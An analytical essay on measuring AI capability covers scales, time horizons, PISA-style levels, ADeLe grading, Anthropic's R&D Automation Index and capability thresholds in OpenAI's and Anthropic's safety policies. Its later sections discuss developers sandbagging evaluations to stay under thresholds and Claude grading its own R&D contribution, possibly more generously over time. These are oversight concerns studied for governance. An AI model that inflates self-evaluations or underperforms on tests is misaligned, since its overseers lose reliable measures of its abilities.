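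The shape of the curve could matter more as METR adds longer tasks. The longest so far took people about 30 hours, and the line may not stay straight beyond that. If week-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than two-day tasks, a small improvement could take the time horizon from two days to a week, and the chart would show a sudden jump. If week-long tasks are far more difficult, the horizon could stall at two days while AI kept improving as fast as before. METR's formula would hide this difference in difficulty, but repeating Nguyen and Fithian's analysis with the new tasks would reveal it.

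### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Saying that progress has sped up means comparing gains from different periods, so the claim depends on how the scale is spaced. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in how fast the best models' capability was rising and found one in April 2024, when the rate went from 0.35 to 0.69 raw units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. Kwa and colleagues had already found a similar change in time horizons, whose doubling time fell from seven months to about four.

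Tests for changes in the speed of progress tend to find them even when there are none. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on artificial data with a constant rate of progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for that evidence in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, including a straight line, a line with a bend and several accelerating curves. It fitted each trend to the scores of earlier AI models and checked how well the trend predicted the scores of later ones, mainly over the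 following six months.

A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three measures best. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones in late 2024. These models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

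WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions, which might explain the lack of acceleration. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

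Lewis thinks changes in the tests could explain much of the apparent speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding them tilts a general index towards those strengths. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks.

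The ECI's penalty on extreme values may add to the effect. Lewis finds that the newer slopes are about twice as steep without the penalty. If the penalty understates a steep benchmark's slope, it will overstate the gaps between the models tested on that benchmark.

He explains METR's chart similarly. METR combined very short tasks with much longer ones, on which a small gain in reliability per step raises the success rate far more. Steady progress would then look faster once the leading models had mastered the short tasks and their scores depended on the long ones. But the timing fits poorly, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, about a year before the supposed bend. METR tested few leading models between those dates, so the bend might have come earlier than the trend line shows, but that needs checking.

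Ho and colleagues looked for a related distortion by comparing recent benchmarks that leading developers publicise with those they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 raw units higher on the publicised ones, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that developers inflate the index by training for famous tests. It doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation, because maths and coding could be overrepresented in both groups.

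The four measures aren't independent either, since the maths index and the ECI share some benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures showing a speed-up are concentrated in programming and maths, where a computer can easily check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on such tasks very probably sped up in 2024. The evidence for a speed-up in general capability is much weaker, and the one measure covering less familiar tasks showed no speed-up.

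### Nine minutes at Google

If equal steps on a benchmark are equal gains in practice, each doubling of the time horizon should bring a similar improvement at work. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, tests this with figures that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He finds an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

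Naam compares these lengths with 80% time horizons estimated from the ECI, using the rule of five points per doubling. The estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is slightly more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular staff in one test. If the companies' figures refer to the speed of their own experts, correcting for this difference would reduce Naam's gaps to a factor of between 2 and 8. Converting from ECI scores adds uncertainty, because the conversion rule comes from older models with shorter horizons. Over 25 points, a horizon that doubles every five points grows by a factor of 32, but one that doubles every six points grows by a factor of only 18.

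Whether the gap is changing matters more here than its size. If AI could always handle tasks 33 times as long on METR's benchmark as in real work, a doubling on the benchmark would mean a doubling in real work. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the forecasts he examined. If he is right, equal steps on the benchmark have brought smaller and smaller gains in OpenAI's research. But the data cover four months at one company, and its staff may have given AI more ambitious or messier tasks as the models improved.

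Naam also writes that the ECI is designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities, but Epoch AI describes its scale as linear. Both can cite the same scores because they mean different things by "capability".

### Which claims can survive a change of scale?

One way to avoid the dispute is to treat every score as ordinal and keep only the claims that stay true under any rescaling that preserves the scores' order. For example, GPT-5's score is 1.2 times GPT-4's on the ECI, 1.7 times on the raw scale and about 45 times in hours. "Twice as capable" therefore has no fixed meaning, but GPT-5 scores higher on all three.

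| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes |
| A model first passed GPT-4's level on a given date | Yes |
| One developer reached a given level six months after another | Yes |
| The latest upgrade was bigger than the one before | No |
| Progress doubled in speed after April 2024 | No |
| GPT-5 is twice as capable as GPT-4 | No |

Ho and colleagues found that capability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, but a simple change of scale would remove this acceleration. If every point below the level reached that month counted as 1.95 points, the two rates would be equal and every model would keep its rank. That scale would need a justification, such as Lewis's argument about steeper benchmarks, but the rankings alone can't rule it out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index has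 been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. A change of scale could remove that acceleration too.

A claim that holds after a change of scale can still be unreliable, because two models with close scores may swap places in a rerun. The ECI and the time horizon are also based on different tasks, so switching between them can change the order of models as well as the spacing.

Dates are especially useful for comparing developers because they measure gaps in months. If an open model is eight ECI points behind the leader, people can disagree about what a point is worth. If it reached GPT-5's level nine months after GPT-5 did, the gap is easier to interpret because everyone agrees on the length of a month. But even dates can't show whether progress is speeding up, because the levels being dated may not be equally far apart.

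## Can a scale have both levels and a continuous score?

School tests have combined levels with continuous scores for more than twenty years. The OECD's PISA tests compare 15-year-olds across countries in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD publishes each country's average score and the share of its pupils at each level.

### Why PISA has a level 1c

When the OECD set up PISA's reading scale in 2000, it fixed the average across its member countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. PISA puts questions on the same scale as pupils, placing each question at the score where a pupil has a 62% chance of answering it correctly. Experts cut the scale into bands of equal width, about 73 points in reading, and then describe each band by what its questions demand.

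| Reading level | Starts at | What a pupil can typically do | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 698 | Understand long, abstract texts in which the relevant information is hard to find | 2009 |
| 2 to 5 | 407, 480, 553, 626 | At level 2, find the main idea of a moderately long text | 2000 |
| 1a | 335 | Recognise the main theme of a text on a familiar topic | 2000, as "level 1" |
| 1b | 262 | Find one prominent fact in a short text | 2009 |
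| 1c | 189 | Understand the literal meaning of short, simple sentences | 2018 |

The width of the bands gives "being at a level" a fairly exact meaning. A pupil who has just reached a level has a 62% chance of answering its easiest question correctly and a 42% chance on its hardest, so they would get about half marks on a test drawn evenly from that level. For a pupil at the top of the level, the chances are 78% on the easiest question and 62% on the hardest. The OECD's AI indicators have no such rule, so their raters had to decide for themselves what counts as robust performance.

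The 62% is a convention. With the simple logistic curve that PISA used at first, requiring 80% instead would have moved every question about 80 points up the scale. Pupils' scores would have stayed the same, but the description of what they can do would have dropped by more than a level.

Before 2009, PISA gave almost no information about pupils who scored below 335, because it had few questions they could answer. The OECD wrote easier questions, estimated their positions on the existing scale and added level 1b below the old level 1. Level 1 became 1a but kept its range, and levels 2 to 5 kept their names and cut points. The OECD added another level at the bottom in the same way in 2018. A pupil with 300 points was "below level 1" in 2006 and would be at level 1b today. This comparison works only if 300 points means the same in both years, which takes separate work to ensure.

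AI scores could have labels of this kind. The ECI already puts benchmarks and models on one scale, so Epoch AI could describe each range of scores by the benchmarks on which a model in that range should score 50%. Readers would get a plain description of each level and could still see movement within it. But the labels would fit some models poorly, because which tasks are hard varies more between models than between pupils. A label based on a coding benchmark would understate how well many Claude models code, and one based on an image benchmark would overstate how well they handle images.

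PISA is also expensive. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a round that tested 400,000 to 450,000 pupils in 57 countries. Testing models costs far less, but someone would constantly have to write questions for levels that no model has reached.

### Grading the questions

PISA measures how hard a question is by giving it to pupils. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the question itself, using written descriptions of what it demands. Its system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which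 make it harder without demanding more ability. A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example tasks per level. For example, a puzzle about how the first and last of several overlapping groups are related, given statements such as "no C are D", might be at level 4 for logical reasoning but is at level 0 for understanding other minds. The levels are meant to match how rare success is among people. A group of about 1,000 people should have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level 3 question, which means that about three people in 1,000 can. At level 4, about three in 10,000 can.

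Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced nearly 290,000 grades. They then ran 15 language models on the questions.

The levels of demand are whole numbers, but a model's ability on a scale is continuous. To find it, they calculate the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve and read off the point where success falls to 50%. At each level they use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a model doesn't fail a chemistry question because the logic is difficult. That left 3,785 questions for knowledge of natural science. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3.

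The ability should also depend much less than a percentage does on which questions are in the test. If someone added 500 copies of every level 5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Unlike an ECI score, the ability doesn't depend on other models' results.

Scores on the 18 abilities also show what changed between models. Knowledge scores mostly rose with model size. Reasoning models improved in logic and mathematics, as expected, and also in understanding other minds. However, only about 300 questions tested that last ability.

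### Can the grades predict success on new tasks?

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model. It uses a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. The table shows how often the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect predictor 1.00. The comparison column is for a Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions.

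| What was new to the predictor | Demand levels, all models | Full text, all models | Demand levels, OpenAI's o1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| The task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Using nineteen numbers thus worked as well as using the full text on familiar kinds of question, and better on unfamiliar ones. Training took four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version.

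These results are better evidence for the grades than for the abilities, because the predictor learns from thousands of a model's answers and doesn't use the 50% points at all. Prediction on new benchmarks was worse for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, than for GPT-4o (0.83). Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still had a fair chance of succeeding at level 5.

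That shortage affects the ability scores too. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight, so that each curve eventually comes down. An ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on this assumption. Models have improved a lot since o1, so more of them will now be in this range. Zhou and colleagues plan to keep the current descriptions and write a second set that would divide only the questions now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. The lower levels would stay where they are, as in PISA.

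### How far can an AI's grades be trusted?

A person needs 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 questions on a single scale, so grading the whole collection once by hand would take roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

Five of the paper's co-authors checked a sample of 900 grades, with three people on each. They discussed large disagreements, settled on a grade and compared it with GPT-4o's. Agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement among the co-authors before their discussion was 0.83.

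The agreement index compares the disagreement between raters with what random grading would produce. On six levels, by the usual formula, an index of 0.86 means that GPT-4o and the human consensus typically differed by about nine-tenths of a level. The paper also calls this figure a rank correlation in one passage, and if that is correct, the conversion doesn't apply. Errors of that size should mostly average out over thousands of questions, but they make the grade of any single question fairly unreliable. The check also provides little evidence about shared mistakes, because the human raters helped write the paper and some of the questions were beyond their expertise.

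GPT-4o did worse at finding faulty questions, which Zhou and colleagues also used it for. They removed about 16% of the original collection based on its output. When a computer scientist reviewed 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, the reviewer agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell on the other 62%.

GPT-4o graded the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested, and it was the easiest model to predict. Its role as grader doesn't seem to explain this, because it was also the easiest model for the two predictors that didn't use its grades.

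### One person in ten, or one in a hundred?

Zhou and colleagues intended each level on every scale to be ten times rarer among people than the level below, a rate they set by rule of thumb. Romero and colleagues tried to check this rate using people's actual answers to questions from PISA and four other collections of school and reasoning tests.

The people who take such tests aren't representative of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to adjust the results. For example, one PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute, and asks for his speed in metres per minute and kilometres per hour. In the PISA sample, 19% of pupils answered correctly. The language model is given the question, this percentage and a description of the pupils, and estimates how many people in the world would answer correctly, allowing for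 age, schooling, forgetting and health.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so these estimates can't be checked directly. Romero and colleagues instead asked the models to predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup, such as women or younger people. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that the full group would do as well as the subgroup gave a larger error of 7 points.

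On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models' errors were 12 to 16 points. Using one country's results unadjusted gave an error of 13 and ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately, though the two figures cover different sets of countries. The models did moderately well for the United States, England and Australia, with a correlation of 0.59 between predicted and real results. For a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. This is a serious problem for a scale that is supposed to represent all of humanity, because most people don't live in English-speaking countries.

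Romero and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much rarer success becomes with each level. They plotted log₁₀ of the rarity against the level, fitted a line through the averages and converted its slope m into a base, B = 10^m, which should be 10 everywhere.

| Scale | Base: one level up divides success by | Three levels up divide it by |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for all scales | 10 | 1,000 |
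| Volume (time needed) | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

If these bases are roughly right, level 4 on one scale is not comparable with level 4 on another. A model that rises from level 1 to level 4 in comprehension overtakes far fewer people than one that does so in attention. The bases also undermine Zhou and colleagues' claim that their scales are ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3.

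I wouldn't use the individual bases yet. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages, with few questions at the hard end. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions with higher grades looked easier. The idea is still good, because anyone can understand a unit like "one person in 1,000 can do this". But it needs better data on people and a decision about which people to count. Romero and colleagues note that a world population includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier for AI to reach.

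### Adding up the grades

Adding up coarse grades is a simpler way to get a continuous number. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) does this. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each. Each area is split into narrower abilities worth a few points each. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

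| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

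The total moves more smoothly than a scale of five levels would, and the profile behind it is easy to read. But someone who sees only "27% to 57%" would miss that three areas hadn't improved at all. The total would rise to 67% whether the next ten points came from a first working long-term memory or from small gains in vision, hearing and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, because it had no points for storing memories.

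Weighting the ten areas equally is also a choice. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80%, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 51%. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, because the remaining points may not be as easy to gain as the earlier ones. Running the tests takes some effort because they cover sound and images as well as text, but coarse grades don't need the thousands of questions that ADeLe uses.

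### The share of work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which adds up grades for work instead of abilities. The index measures how much of the company's own AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the grades come from an Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

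IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude graders assigned the levels. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5.

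The figure of about 90% includes the 26%, but it is easy to misread. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which sounds like separate shares.

Grading tasks separately avoids the weakness of Sheridan's single level for a whole system, and the percentage can move every month.

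But it brings back the problem of cut points. The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, so it rose more than 26-fold in six months. Suppose Claude's independence varies from task to task along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves towards AL4 at a constant speed. If the share starts at 1% and reaches 26% after six months, the monthly figures are 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 18 and 26%. The share roughly doubles each month at first, even though the curve's speed is constant, because the thin end of the curve crosses the AL4 cut point before the thick middle does. The share at AL3 or above has little room left to grow, and the share at AL5 hasn't started to grow, so the headline depends almost entirely on one cut point.

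The total also doesn't show which kinds of work changed. If it rises from 26% to 30%, Claude might now lead some experiments, or it might lead more routine data cleaning. The share could even rise without any change in what Claude can do, if Anthropic weighted categories by how often they occur and staff gave Claude more of the kinds of work it already led. Results for the main branches of the tree would help readers distinguish these cases.

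Claude's role as both investigator and grader is a bigger concern. A person who knows the work could say whether a supervisor only supervised, but an AI grader has to infer it from records, which may leave out spoken conversations. A new version of Claude might also grade more generously than the last, which would look like progress. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Without a standard method, another company's 26% wouldn't be comparable to Anthropic's. Having staff grade a random sample of the tasks each time would be a fairly easy way to check Claude's grades.

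### Three times as fast

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt names levels after the values of a single quantity. He calls a system a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is the AI tools available in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and it gets a period such as six months to learn to use it.

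He names 3x and 10x as levels, but anyone who needs a 5x level can use one without redefining the others. The multiple also has an obvious meaning for people who worry that AI will speed up its own development.

It covers only labour, because AI research also needs computing power. Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing power, which faster staff wouldn't change. If Y is the labour multiple and t is the share of the extra speed lost while waiting for computers, then:

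overall speed-up = 2/5 × (1 + (Y − 1)(1 − t)) + 3/5

With Y = 3 and t = 25%, overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast. It would be 1.8 times as fast if t were 0% and 1.4 times if t were 50%. For a 10x AI he guesses 3.2 times, which implies that t is about 39%. The loss is larger in that case because the wait for computers gets worse as staff get faster. He prefers labour as the measure so that people who disagree about t can still agree on a system's level.

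The multiple is hard to measure. A company could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare the times, but staff would have to do some tasks without tools they now use all day. A large speedup on some tasks can also produce a much smaller speedup overall. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the total takes 55% as long, so staff are only about 1.8 times as fast.

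Anthropic's index can't replace such a trial. Suppose its shares measured staff time and the 26% that Claude leads took no staff time. If nothing else got faster, staff would be 1.35 times as fast. If the roughly 64% of work at AL3 also took a quarter of the time, staff would be 3.8 times as fast. The index would be 26% in both cases.

Greenblatt tentatively guessed that a 3x AI would be able to do tasks that take people about four hours. METR's time-horizon estimates for leading models passed four hours some time ago. That doesn't necessarily make those models 3x AIs, because METR measures time horizons on tidy tasks, while Greenblatt's multiple depends on how useful AI is in a real company.

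The single quantity also doesn't cover the top of Greenblatt's scale, because asking how much AI speeds up employees makes little sense once it no longer needs human help. He describes the two levels above 10x in words, as Morris and colleagues do. The first is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work, at twice the speed and no more than five times the cost. The second is AI that is far beyond people in general. Greenblatt later wished he had added a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which he would probably put just below the top-expert level.

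A reader found a problem lower on the scale. Developers train reasoning models partly on data that other AI models produce and check, at a scale people could not match. Employees who worked twice as fast but had no AI for this might not be able to build such models at all, so even a fairly modest model might already count as more than 2x. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then pointed out that this definition could also underrate an AI. One that was mediocre at employees' usual work but excellent at mass-producing training exercises could set off very rapid progress while rated below 2x. Greenblatt suggested that a system could qualify either by doubling the speed of ordinary work or by making overall AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast. That would cover the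 dangerous case, but the level would no longer be a value of one quantity, and the second test brings back the dispute about computing power that he had wanted to avoid.

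## Do safety rules need levels or scores?

A safety rule ties a level of capability to something a developer must do, such as guarding a model's files more closely or blocking certain requests. Capability may rise smoothly, but most of these actions are all or nothing; for example, a company either releases a model or holds it back. Even a rule based on a continuous score therefore needs a threshold, just as a speed limit is a single number even though cars can travel at any speed.

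A developer could strengthen some safeguards gradually, for example by spending more on security with every extra ECI point. But outsiders would struggle to judge whether it had spent enough. They can much more easily tell whether it kept a promise to take a specific step at a specific threshold.

### What a threshold costs

Measurement errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards at an ECI score of 150, and scores have a typical error of two points. A model whose true score is 149 will measure above 150 about 31% of the time, and a model at 151 will measure below 150 equally often. The first mistake costs the developer money and annoys its users, while the second could put a dangerous model on the market without the extra safeguards.

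A developer can reduce the chance of the second mistake by acting early. If it acts at any measured score above 146.7 (150 − 1.645 × 2), it has at most a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly 150. If scores rise by 15 points a year, this brings the safeguards forward by less than three months.

If a threshold is defined in words, people can also argue about what the words mean. OpenAI's 2025 definition of its top risk level for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether six systems are "many".

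Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. French labour law adds duties once a firm has 50 employees, and unusually many French firms have 49. An AI developer can stay below a threshold without making its model weaker, by testing it with a small budget or poor tools, or by stopping the tests once the results look reassuring.

### OpenAI drops its lower levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four areas of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

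OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels because they had no operational role in its work. Under the old rules, it could release a model rated either low or medium, so the difference between them didn't change any decision.

But the medium level had given the public some notice. For chemical and biological risks, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in 2024 and o1 medium later that year, then treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. With only two levels, readers would have seen no change in the rating before July 2025. They would still have had OpenAI's written warning in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological threats.

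OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named the model OpenAI's first at the Critical cyber level, and OpenAI began a limited rollout two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

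High and Critical were about seven months apart. Someone who followed only the official level would have seen no change in that time, even though OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it changed the level.

### Anthropic separates the danger from the defence

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASL) in 2023 and modelled them on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, ASL-2 those that show early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It left higher levels to be defined later.

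At first, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both how dangerous a model was and how well Anthropic had to protect it. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to the protections and used a set of capability thresholds to determine which protections a model needed.

This made it easier to protect a model without first proving that it was dangerous. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It hadn't concluded that the model had passed the relevant capability threshold, but it couldn't clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI gave a similar reason for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

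When a developer treats a model as above a threshold "as a precaution", it applies safeguards unless it finds good evidence that the model is safe, instead of waiting for good evidence that the model is dangerous. This makes sense when missing a dangerous model is much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one. If a miss is nine times as bad, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10%.

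The drawback is that "High" can mean either that a model has an ability or that OpenAI couldn't rule it out, so the official levels are a poor record of when models gained abilities.

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. Crossing CB-2 therefore requires more than significant help to such actors, and someone has to decide how much help is enough.

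### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and in late 2026 this became the hardest case so far. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, is close to this.

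The other way depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of that speed, meaning one year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline". The baseline takes into account the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

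The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If the polls were even roughly right, staff would already have far exceeded a threshold of twofold productivity.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the two numbers can be so different. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives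 a similar answer. A doubling requires a labour multiple of 4.3 if staff lose a quarter of their extra speed waiting for computers, and 6 if they lose half.

### What 1.9 can and can't settle

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. As The Indian Express reports, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

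The measured rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 2 if its logarithm follows a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable because the interval is lopsided around 1.9, as intervals for ratios often are. In logarithms, the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.03. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.16. The logarithm of 2 is 0.05 above the logarithm of 1.9, or about a third of a standard deviation, which gives the 37% chance.

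Even this number depends on where the bell curve is centred. Moving the centre from 1.9 to 2.05, the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale, raises the chance to 56%, so the same published interval supports both "probably below 2" and "probably above 2". The policy's phrase "observe or expect" doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be, but a cautious developer would act at either probability.

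According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and covers only the error in each model's score. The choice matters because an Anthropic system card had recently given a lower figure, 1.7, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models it included. Outsiders who see only released models can't repeat the calculation.

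The index's units affect the estimate even more. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A rate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far past the threshold. METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks and judges the rate to be around 2, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

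METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy calls for a stricter comparison, with the fastest extended period of progress. If progress in that period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its subjective estimate is that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have brought the rate to about 1.7. That falls short of a doubling caused entirely by AI, but the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part, and 80% is surely substantial. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's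 staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real danger if the evidence includes new training methods, but the public must still rely on METR for the part of the rule that most needs outside scrutiny.

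### Two readings of the same threshold

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on the twofold threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic, amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
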